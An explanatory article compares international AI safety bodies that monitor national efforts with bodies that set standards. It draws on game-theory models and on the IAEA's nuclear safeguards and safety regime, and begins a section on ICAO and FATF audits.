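# International bodies for AI safety: monitoring national efforts or setting safety standards

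## What an international AI safety body could do

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. National governments write most of the law on it. An international AI safety body is an organisation, or a standing arrangement between governments, that does part of this work across borders. The usual reason for wanting one is that a company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in dozens of others, exposing them all to any risks the home regulator missed.

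The idea of an international AI safety body became a political proposal in spring 2023, when three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for a superintelligence agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported it. Within a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for one institution had faded and many people expected several overlapping ones. That leaves open which institution should do what. In particular, checking and helping with each country's safety efforts is a separate job from deciding what level of safety is enough.

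### Two roles and the work between them

In the **monitoring role**, an international body observes, reviews, verifies or supports what states do, but does not decide the level of safety they must reach. In the **standard-setting role**, it sets requirements or limits and expects states or developers to meet them. The requirements may be voluntary or binding. Binding requirements create a legal duty, whether or not anyone can enforce it. A monitor can therefore have more power than a standard-setter. For example, inspectors who can enter a building at short notice intrude more than a committee that publishes guidelines.

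Real bodies usually combine several functions. Nine of them matter for AI:

| Function | What the body does | What it measures states against |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Reports what AI systems can do and how good the evidence of risk is | Nothing |
| Sharing methods | Circulates tests, data and tools | Nothing |
| Training regulators | Teaches national officials to do their own oversight | Nothing, or national law |
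| Joint research | Pools researchers and computing power to find safer techniques | Nothing |
| Peer review | Sends experts from other states to examine one state's arrangements and recommend changes | Good practice, or the state's own plans |
| Audit of states | Checks a state's laws and regulator systematically and records a result | A common standard |
| Verification | Gathers evidence, independently of the party under scrutiny, that it keeps a commitment | That commitment |
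| Writing standards | Decides a requirement or limit | Supplies the measure itself |
| Enforcement | Attaches a consequence to a failure | A requirement, plus a finding of breach |

The right-hand column matters most because audits and verification need a standard or commitment to check against. The body's own members, a different organisation or the state under review may set it. Even rigorous verification can confirm only that a country has kept its commitment, which may be weak.

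Some of the more modest functions also come close to setting standards. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes common testing platforms, benchmark datasets and risk-assessment tools as technical support for national regulators who lack their own. But once every regulator runs the same evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves), the people who chose what it measures and which scores count as worrying have partly set a standard.

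### Outcomes and procedures

A requirement can specify a safety outcome or a procedure. A *safety outcome* is a result that developers must achieve and that someone can check. For example, a rule could require that no released model give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, as measured on a named test. A *procedure* is a step that developers must follow, such as running that test before release and reporting the score. A developer could follow this procedure, get an alarming score and still release the model. The outcome rule would forbid that, but it works only if the parties trust the test and agree on a limit for the score.

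Monitoring and setting standards often overlap. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that regulators might ask a developer for a structured case that a planned training run is acceptably safe, much as nuclear regulators do for power plants. Submitting the case is a procedure, but "acceptably" refers to an outcome, so whoever judges what is acceptable is setting the standard, whatever their formal role.

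Thresholds also cause confusion, because a threshold can settle who has a duty without settling how safe a model must be. A threshold is a stated level of capability, risk or computing power at which a duty or limit begins to apply. Rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, often use training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Belfield explains that regulators would rather attach duties to dangerous capabilities, but they often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. They can know compute beforehand, so they use it as a proxy. By 2024, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP had become common.

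The distinction also affects what counts as a breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates substantive violations from procedural ones and describes two ways to treat a party that refuses to cooperate with checks. Other parties could presume that the refusal hides a substantive violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Or the agreement could require cooperation, which would make the refusal itself a procedural violation. A refusal is much easier to prove than any violation it might conceal, so negotiators have a reason to include procedural rules even when the outcome is what they care about.

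### What researchers have proposed

The most widely used classification of the options is in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, a group that included academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The paper lists eight functions. Four concern research and access to technology, and four concern rules: setting safety norms and standards, supporting their implementation, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. It then groups the functions into four institutional models.

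- A **Commission on Frontier AI** would bring experts together to establish a scientific position on opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. Its main troubles would be politicisation and a thin research base.
- An **Advanced AI Governance Organization** would set international standards, help states to implement them and possibly monitor compliance.
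- A **Frontier AI Collaborative** would be a public-private partnership that develops or buys advanced systems and spreads access to them. It might also spread dangerous capabilities.
- An **AI Safety Project** would gather leading researchers and give them computing power and access to companies' models for safety work. It could draw those researchers away from the laboratories where the models are built.

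Ho and colleagues give the Governance Organization two objectives. The first is to internationalise and harmonise regulation. Common standards save each national regulator from working out what to require, put pressure on governments that lag, and reduce friction between legal systems. The second is to monitor compliance where states have an incentive to undercut each other. Monitoring ranges from mild to intrusive, and agreement gets harder to reach at each step. In the mildest form, states report on themselves. In a stronger form, the organisation reviews whether each jurisdiction has adopted good rules and sometimes whether it enforces them, as the international bodies for aviation and financial crime do. In the most intrusive form, inspectors look for large data centres and go inside.

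In their summary table, Ho and colleagues mark standards and implementation support as needed for harmonising regulation, and monitoring as not needed. For managing geopolitical risk, meaning the danger that rivalry itself creates, they mark monitoring and control of inputs as needed and standard-setting as not needed. Safe development and use is the only goal for which they mark standards as needed and monitoring as "maybe". By this account, the two roles address different problems, and a body could reasonably have one without the other. The geopolitical row is the weak point, because a monitor still needs an agreement to monitor, and states set standards themselves when they negotiate one.

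In *International AI Institutions* (2023), a review for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos sort 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models. Two would build consensus, one among scientists and the other among governments, which may also agree on norms. The other five would coordinate national rules, enforce standards or bans, respond to emergencies and keep relations stable, run joint research, or share out the technology and its benefits. Enforcement proposals are "particularly widespread and prevalent", and many are for some version of a nuclear agency for AI. Maas and Villalobos found two proposals for emergency response. Most proposals for political consensus-building would have existing forums such as the G20 take on AI, so they add few new institutions to the count.

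These numbers count papers and op-eds, so they do not measure support among governments, and the review predates most of the AI forums that now exist. Maas and Villalobos also conclude that most of the proposals are vague about the features an institution would need to work. Still, politicians seem to have leaned the same way. Nabil, a critic of the idea, observes in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that international leaders most often suggested variants of the Governance Organization, the model among the four that would set standards and might also monitor compliance with them.

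### A two-state example

Whether monitoring is enough depends on what states gain by cheating. Suppose two states each choose strict or lax rules for AI developers. The numbers are invented and show how well one state does overall, where higher is better.

| | The other state is strict | The other state is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Own rules strict** | 4 | 0 |
| **Own rules lax** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

When the payoff for being lax against a strict partner is 3, a state with a strict partner does better by staying strict, which yields 4, so mutual strictness is stable. Mutual laxity is also stable, because a state that turned strict alone would drop from 2 to 0. Each state's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If it gives the other a probability *x* of being strict, its average payoff is 4*x* under strict rules and 3*x* + 2(1 − *x*), or 2 + *x*, under lax ones. Strictness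 has the higher average payoff once *x* exceeds two thirds. Reliable information can be enough to keep both states strict, because a monitor that both believe raises *x* above two thirds and neither has any reason to cheat. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

If the 3 is changed to a 5, each state does better with lax rules, whether the other is strict (5 against 4) or lax (2 against 0). Both states end up with 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines by the order of its payoffs, from highest to lowest: cheating a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual cheating, and cooperating with a cheater. Information alone does not help here, because a government that receives a truthful report that the other state is strict can get 5 by choosing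 lax rules.

A penalty of *p* on every lax state changes that. Against a strict partner, laxity then yields 5 − *p*, which is less than the 4 from strictness when *p* exceeds 1, so mutual strictness becomes stable. Against a lax partner, laxity yields 2 − *p*, which is less than the 0 from strictness when *p* exceeds 2, so strictness is then the best choice whatever the partner does. When *p* is between 1 and 2, the penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, and the monitor's reports are valuable again.

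Inspectors miss some breaches. If they detect a breach with probability *q*, the expected loss from a breach is *qp*, and the two conditions become *qp* > 1 and *qp* > 2. With a penalty of 4, mutual strictness is stable once inspectors catch more than a quarter of breaches, and strictness is always best once they catch more than half. Strict states may also be penalized by mistake, which is more likely when the rule is vague. If this happens with probability *f*, the conditions become (*q* − *f*)*p* > 1 and (*q* − *f*)*p* > 2.

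No world government exists to collect *p*, but states that deal with each other repeatedly can impose it themselves. Suppose a strict state responds to another's laxity by becoming lax permanently. The state that cheated gains 1 in the first round (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). If a government values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, cheating brings no net gain once *d* reaches one third. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds a similar response into a model of two AI powers that agree to pause. Each power gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that goes unanswered, and 1.0 from an open race. Cheating therefore gains a state 0.7 if it goes unanswered, but being caught in time lowers its payoff by 2.2, from 3.2 to 1.0. A detection probability of about 32 per cent is enough to deter cheating, though a state that cheated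 anyway would still succeed about two times in three. The burden of monitoring must also not exceed each country's gain from cooperation, and mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing course alone.

All of this assumes that both states mean the same thing by "strict". Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, pointed out that reciprocity between states requires the ability to tell cooperation from defection. If one government thinks a developer's own pre-release test is strict, and the other thinks only independent approval is, the second will mistake the first's honest compliance for cheating and retaliate. Agreeing on the meaning matters even more when the game is repeated, because repeated games have many stable outcomes that favour different players. The forum essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are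 Schelling Problems* points out that players with incompatible demands can end up punishing each other forever. Someone has to choose which outcome to aim for, and that is a standard-setter's job even where the states do the punishing themselves.

Researchers disagree about whether the real number is nearer to 3 or to 5. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, each side values its own capability minus a share of its rival's, so any pause for safety loses ground, and both sides cut safety effort to the lowest viable level. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma, because even the winner would risk war, loss of control and the collapse of its own political system. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual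 racing 1, racing alone 2 and abstaining alone 0. By the calculation used above, a state should then hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But this conclusion depends on the 10 for mutual restraint, and a government that doubts the dangers would not value restraint so highly.

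*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race that carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In the model, the stable outcome depends mainly on how bad each state thinks an uncontrolled system would be, compared with the advantage of winning. Both states pause if both think it bad enough, and both race if neither does. The intermediate cases are a trust dilemma and a lopsided case in which the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake. If the model is right, scientific assessment matters more than its modest place in the table of functions suggests. Verification doesn't change the payoffs, but an assessment that governments believe can change the payoffs they perceive, for example from 5 to 3, or from 3 to 5 if the evidence is reassuring.

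The same institution may face more than one of these games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. It classes standard-setting as a coordination game, in which the parties want to agree but may prefer different terms. Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) argues that cooperation is more likely when exploiting others brings little gain, being exploited does little harm, and each side expects the other to cooperate. Monitoring mostly affects these expectations, while changing the gains and losses requires rules and consequences for breaking them.

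### The case for each role

The oldest argument for limiting an international body to monitoring is sovereignty. Nabil contends that governments with divergent values will not accept a common authority over a risk they define differently. China, Russia and the United States can agree that nuclear proliferation is bad, but experts still dispute long-term AI risk. He proposes that the UN offer voluntary frameworks and serve as an information hub for countries that want help. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds the same objection across the literature, that nothing has produced a consensus on AI like the one that followed Hiroshima.

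Sovereignty can also be a reason to prefer standards over monitoring, because an inspector may see things that a government wants to hide, while publishing a standard reveals nothing about a country. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to threaten a country's security. In a proposal reviewed by Maas and Villalobos, Robert Trager and colleagues try to avoid this problem by having an international body certify whole jurisdictions. National regulators, rather than foreign inspectors, would deal with the companies, and certified states would restrict trade with uncertified ones.

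Speed is a better argument for monitoring, because reviewers can ask new questions every year without reopening a treaty. International standard-setting is slow, and Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that models on the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, binding conventions are impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term.

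Setting standards too quickly carries the opposite danger, of fixing a bad one in place. Belfield says, for example, that governments intend the compute threshold to rise over time so that it covers only the few largest systems. Yet Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model of a given performance falls about tenfold every two years, partly because better methods need less computation. The threshold should therefore rise if it is meant to follow the frontier, but fall if it is meant to catch a particular dangerous capability. A treaty that set a single number without stating its purpose would end up covering too many systems or missing dangerous ones, and every signatory would share the error. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds the risk of regulatory capture, in which the industry steers the institution meant to govern it. The industry would gain far more from steering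 an international standard than a national one.

On the other hand, a common standard could help prevent a race to the bottom, in which governments relax their rules for fear of losing business or power to those with looser ones. Some of this has already happened, if the examples in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* are representative. Companies fell short of safety commitments and rushed releases, and lobbyists in the US Congress appear to have defeated a push for regulation by arguing that strict rules would hand the American lead to China. That argument would lose most of its force if China had to meet the same rules and someone could show that it did. The evidence doesn't prove that a common standard would have changed the vote, since lobbyists have other arguments. But it does show a payoff of the 5 kind influencing domestic politics, where monitoring without a common standard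 would do little to help.

The remaining argument for an agreed minimum standard is that every state can keep its commitments while their combined effort falls short. A government that sets its own level of safety weighs the cost to its own industry against the harm to its own people, and leaves out harm to everyone else. An honest monitor will then report full compliance even though the total is inadequate. A strict country also benefits less from its own rules than it should, because its residents can use, and be harmed by, models built elsewhere. The Carnegie paper therefore calls for backstops for governments that cannot or will not regulate. Monitoring can identify such a government, but judging that it has done too little requires an agreed minimum.

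States may be more willing to accept such a minimum if it looks technical. Maas and Villalobos cite work by Nora von Ingersleben, who found that American and Chinese experts readily collaborate on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to collaborate on ethical ones. Experts could settle a technical matter such as the format for reporting test results, but they cannot settle how much risk of catastrophe to accept by calling that technical too. Belfield imagines reaching the harder questions gradually, starting with joint evaluations, followed by a network of national safety institutes, safeguards developed at summits, monitoring of compliance with those safeguards, and finally trial audits and inspections of data centres. In his sequence, monitoring begins as shared testing before standards are set and resumes afterwards, when there are standards to enforce.

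### Four questions for any such body

An organisation's name is a poor guide to its role. For example, an advisory committee can write rules that everybody follows, and an "authority" may have no way to check anything. Four questions are more useful for identifying the role.

1. **Who writes the requirement?** It may be the body's staff, its member governments, outside experts, the companies, or each state for itself. If each state writes its own, the body is a monitor, however strict its reviews.
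2. **How exact is the requirement?** It may state an outcome, a procedure or only an aspiration. This decides whether two honest observers would agree that a state had been "strict", and so how often a penalty would fall on the wrong party.
3. **Who checks, and with what access?** A questionnaire, a visit to the regulator and an inspection of a data centre give very different chances of finding a breach, the *q* of the example.
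4. **What follows a failure?** The consequence, *p*, may be a private recommendation, a public grade, the loss of trade or technology, a legal sanction, or other states' decision to stop complying themselves. It may also be nothing.

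## Nuclear energy: binding inspections and voluntary safety standards

The first and most ambitious proposal for international control of nuclear energy came in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, called for an International Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch's plan drew on a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had overseen for the US government a few months earlier. The report rejected a system of inspection alone. Making reactor fuel involves much of the same work as making a bomb, so inspectors at national plants would have to guess the owners' intentions. If the Authority alone could lawfully do the dangerous work, any national plant doing it would be in violation, whatever its purpose.

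Such an authority goes beyond monitoring and standard-setting, because it runs the plants itself. Baruch also wanted penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The Commission endorsed the plan's main points in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition then stopped the plan in the Security Council.

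The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957, leaves nuclear plants under national control and checks what states do with nuclear material. Its Statute empowers it to run safeguards, which are checks against the military use of nuclear material, and to set safety standards. Under the Statute, safeguards cover whatever the agency supplies or supervises, and anything else only at a state's request. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, created a wider duty by requiring states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. No treaty similarly requires states to accept the agency's safety standards.

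| | Safeguards | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the requirement?** | The NPT creates the duty, and each state's agreement with the IAEA fills in the details | Experts from member states draft the standards, and each state decides what to adopt |
| **How exact is it?** | Numerical: a quantity of material and a time for detecting its loss | Anything from broad principles to engineering advice |
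| **Who checks, and with what access?** | IAEA inspectors, inside the plants | The national regulator, and foreign experts by invitation |
| **What follows a failure?** | A finding by the IAEA's board, then possible referral to the Security Council | Recommendations and embarrassment |

### How safeguards work

A state declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then try to establish that the declaration is correct and complete, according to *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a tutorial from the American non-profit NTI. They aim to promptly detect any diversion to weapons of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect the loss within a month, according to an IAEA (2025) report on Iran.

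Checking that a declaration is correct is largely bookkeeping. Inspectors take the material a plant held at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is there at the end. The two figures rarely match exactly because measurements are imperfect, and at a large plant the error can exceed the amount needed for several bombs. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could be off by up to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore also uses tamper-evident seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has opened a container or moved a cask since the last visit.

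In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images.

Checking that a state has declared everything is harder, because inspectors can't seal a plant they don't know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were regularly visiting its declared sites. The remedy was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives the agency more information and access to more locations in states that separately accept it. By the end of June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA (2025).

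The extra access determines how much the agency can conclude. In its findings for 2024, the IAEA gave 75 states its strongest assurance, that *all* their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 other states with a protocol, it was still evaluating whether undeclared material existed, so it could vouch only for what they had declared. It reached the same limited conclusion for 31 states without a protocol. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that a year later the figure was still 75, and 63 states were still being evaluated. Even with such extensive inspections, fewer than half of the states involved have the strongest assurance, although an unfinished evaluation is not a sign of wrongdoing.

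The agency also needs states' consent to fix its own rules. In 1974 it introduced a simplified protocol for states with little or no nuclear material. In 2005 its 35-member Board of Governors decided that this protocol was a weakness and approved a better version. Fifteen states still had the old version in 2024, and the agency could not draw a conclusion about any of them.

The states with the most dangerous material have the lightest obligations. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States accept safeguards voluntarily, and the agency reports only on "selected facilities" there. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept safeguards only on particular items.

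### What happened when Iran failed

The Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its agreement and can report it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had investigated for years. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, the United States joined on 22 June, and the agency stopped its verification work. The board did not refer Iran to the Council until 9 September 2026, when it voted 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to a Reuters report in Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026).

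The agency can state fairly precisely how much uranium is missing. Before the attacks, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At that level, the stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities, so the agency describes it as enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the enriched uranium remain at one site, but inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites to check.

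The UN Security Council is unlikely to do much about the IAEA board's 2026 referral of Iran. When the board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work and then passed a series of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). But in 2026 Russia and China voted against the referral. Eight days later they vetoed an American proposal to keep a panel of experts that monitored the sanctions, although it had 11 votes in favour. Russia argued that the Council had no legal basis to meet on the matter because the underlying resolution had expired in October 2025, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

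In terms of the two-state example, the agency provides *q*, the chance of detection, but the Security Council controls *p*, the penalty. Between 2006 and 2026, *p* fell because the Council's permanent members stopped agreeing about Iran, though inspectors had not become worse at their job. Bombing was a different kind of penalty. No part of the safeguards system authorised it, and it left the agency knowing less than before.

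It also made Iran warier of inspectors. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under American military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran also complained about a US offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. A government has a reason to keep inspectors out if it thinks their findings might help an attacker choose targets.

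### Safety standards and invited reviews

None of these measures checks whether a reactor is safe. A state could account for all its uranium and still run a plant where a flood could cause a meltdown.

The IAEA's safety standards address that problem. They cover the siting, design and operation of plants, the handling of waste and the independence of the national regulator. They consist of a short set of principles, followed by requirements, which use the word "shall", and guides, which use "should". The standards bind the agency in its own operations and bind states in projects that the agency assists. Otherwise they are voluntary unless a government writes them into national law, as many do.

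A government that wants an outside opinion can invite a team of foreign experts through the agency. Some teams review the national regulator, and others review how a particular plant is run. Each team compares what it sees with the standards, makes recommendations and may return a few years later to see what has changed.

There is little evidence on whether hosts carry out the recommendations, and it probably overstates how often they do. It comes mostly from return visits, where teams tend to find that the host has dealt with most of the recommendations or is making progress. But a return visit also requires an invitation, and a government that ignored the first team has little reason to invite a second.

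Japan is the best-known case of a voluntary review not leading to timely change. In 2007 an IAEA team recommended that Japan clarify how its nuclear regulator and a separate safety commission divided their responsibilities. The division was still unclear in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japan replaced both bodies with a single new regulator in 2012. A clearer division might not have saved the plant, since the tsunami was far higher than its defences. But the review had identified a real weakness four years earlier, and Japan was not obliged to fix it. European Union law now requires member states to invite a review of their regulatory system at least every ten years, but doesn't require them to follow the advice.

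### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Governments created one binding treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants, the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994. Its obligations are broad. Every three years, each party must submit a report "demonstrating compliance with the Convention's Articles", according to the British regulator ONR (2026). The other parties review these reports, and all parties then meet in Vienna for two weeks to discuss them. The duty to take part is binding, but the reviewers rely largely on each government's own report, and the Convention sets no penalty for a bad review.

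The Convention on Nuclear Safety has 98 parties, according to *Convention on Nuclear Safety* by the French regulator ASNR, but 87 took part in the April 2026 review meeting, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Peer review also assumes agreement on which country is responsible for each plant. Russia, which occupies the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, tried to report on it as its own. The UK government replied in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant, and that the occupation prevented Ukraine's regulator from exercising effective control.

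In response to Fukushima, Switzerland proposed making Article 18 of the treaty, on design and construction, stricter. Plants would have to be built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid long-term contamination of the surrounding land. The same objectives would have to be used to identify and make improvements at existing plants. In April 2014 the parties voted by a two-thirds majority to send the proposal to a special conference (Council of the European Union, 2015).

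The conference met on 9 February 2015 and did not adopt the amendment. Diplomats said the United States had derailed it, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015), and opponents argued that it would stall in national parliaments. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, agreed that some countries could hardly have ratified a new text. He added that many feared the cost of refitting old plants, as quoted in Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015).

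The parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), it was meant "to reach the same objective as the proposed amendment". It keeps the Swiss goal for new plants. It also calls for regular safety assessments of existing plants, followed by any "reasonably practicable" improvements, and for national rules to take the IAEA's standards into account. The Declaration is a political commitment, according to the German government's page *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety*, so a state that ignores it breaks no law. However, the German Federal Environment Ministry says that parties have to report on how they are putting the principles into national rules.

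Wanner called this a success for nuclear safety worldwide in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, a release from his own agency, ENSI. His view was defensible because the declaration took effect without waiting for dozens of parliaments, and it stated a safety outcome that reviewers could ask about every three years. But its vaguest phrase, "reasonably practicable", leaves each government to decide how much to spend on its old reactors, which are the most likely to need safety improvements.

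### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed something like an IAEA for AI in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would be subject to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. They also suggested that governments might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. The UN Secretary-General backed the idea in June, praising the IAEA for combining expertise with some regulatory powers and pointing out that only member states could create an AI equivalent.

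OpenAI's founders asked for compulsory safety inspections, which the IAEA does not have. Its compulsory inspections check for diversion of nuclear material, while its safety standards are voluntary. States have refused compulsory safety inspections for nuclear power, even with decades of experience and several accidents to learn from. The founders' proposal is therefore more ambitious than its name suggests, although still well short of Baruch's, since companies would go on running their own projects.

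Much of the criticism concerns what inspectors would count. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent of nuclear material, and that an "IAEA for AI" that ignored this would copy "the institutional form without its epistemic foundation". The usual answer is to count chips and training compute, which are at least physical or measurable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites as its two strongest precedents for this the NPT with the IAEA, and the chemical weapons treaty with its inspectorate.

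Inspectors who counted chips could notice a large undeclared training project, but they would need another method to track the finished model. Nuclear accounting works because material that leaves one place is missing from it. A trained model consists of numbers that anyone with access can copy while the original stays in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing after a theft.

Inspectors would have fewer sites to cover for AI than for nuclear energy. In 2024 the IAEA worked at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, and far fewer data centres can train a frontier model. The harder problem is that the same data centre can serve ordinary customers one week and train a dangerous model the next. Inspectors would have to find out what the machines had been computing, which is what companies and governments most want to keep secret. Acheson and Lilienthal's worry about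 having to guess intentions therefore applies here too.

AI also lacks a settled measure of violation. The nuclear measure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is a rough convention, but it rests on physics, so a state cannot make it obsolete by improving an algorithm. A compute threshold needs frequent revision as training methods improve, and someone must have the authority to revise it. Fifteen states still use a 1974 nuclear protocol, which suggests that revisions can stall when each state must agree to them. An AI agreement would do better to let its technical body update the thresholds without asking each signatory to consent again.

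States accepted inspections under the NPT partly in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, a trade that *The Open-Weight Paradox* and others consider as a model for AI. The supplier of a reactor has continuing leverage because the reactor needs fresh fuel. But AI companies already sell access around the world, and some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Nobody can take back a downloaded model from a state that later refuses inspectors. Suppliers could still withhold the newest chips and models, so a bargain is possible, but it would have to be about access to future technology.

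An AI agreement would also have to place its main obligations on different countries than the NPT does. The NPT places its heaviest duties on states without nuclear weapons and few on the five that had them first. An AI agreement with the same structure would subject nearly every country to inspection except the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. For the agreement to be useful, the leading powers would have to grant inspectors the kind of access they have never granted the IAEA.

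Belfield defends the comparison against the objections that states do not agree about the risk, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. He replies to the last objection that, according to most assessments, the IAEA has been remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards and monitoring for non-compliance. He also points out that the agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but it now conducts intrusive inspections and has 178 member states. An AI agency could also start small and grow.

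This is a good reply to the view that an agency must have all its powers from the start, but it is weaker on timing. The Additional Protocol came forty years after the IAEA was founded, and only after Iraq's secret nuclear program revealed what earlier inspections had missed. Frontier AI changes within months, so if an AI agency strengthened its inspections only after a similar failure, a dangerous model might already have spread.

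*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* finds that when verification proves too hard, scholars turn to other parts of the nuclear record, such as transparency, confidence-building and communities of experts who know each other. The IAEA's safety work belongs on that list. Reviews of national AI regulators would not require access to model weights, and states could begin them without first agreeing on what counts as a diversion. But as with the reviews of Japan's regulator, the host country could ignore the recommendations.

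However, one of the objections that sank the Swiss amendment might matter less for AI. A reactor can run for half a century, so rules that spare existing plants leave most of the danger in place for decades. But AI developers replace their leading models every few months. A requirement that applied only to new models would soon cover most models in commercial use, without developers having to pay to modify older ones. It would not cover older models that people had already downloaded.

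## Aviation and financial crime: common standards with audits of states

Two international bodies go further than the IAEA does with its invited reviews of nuclear regulators. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes safety standards for flying and audits how well each government enforces them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, does the same for rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Neither can fine a country or ground a plane, but both publish their findings, which other governments and banks use to decide whom to do business with.

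| | ICAO | FATF |
|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the requirement?** | A council of member states, with experts from governments and industry | FATF's member governments |
| **How exact is it?** | Detailed technical standards, which auditors check with hundreds of set questions | 40 Recommendations on laws and powers, and 11 outcomes that assessors judge |
| **Who checks, and with what access?** | ICAO auditors, mainly at the national aviation authority | Officials from other governments, who interview ministries, police, regulators and banks |
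| **What follows a failure?** | A low published score, after which other states may restrict the country's airlines | Public listing, after which banks and governments may treat the country as risky |

### How states adopt aviation standards, or opt out

ICAO works under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Expert panels draft a standard, a technical commission reviews it and member states comment. ICAO's Council, a smaller group of states elected by the full membership, then adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote. It takes effect unless a majority of all member states register disapproval. The process usually takes about two years, which is slow for AI, but it doesn't require every state's agreement, whereas the IAEA needed each state to agree to replace its 1974 protocol.

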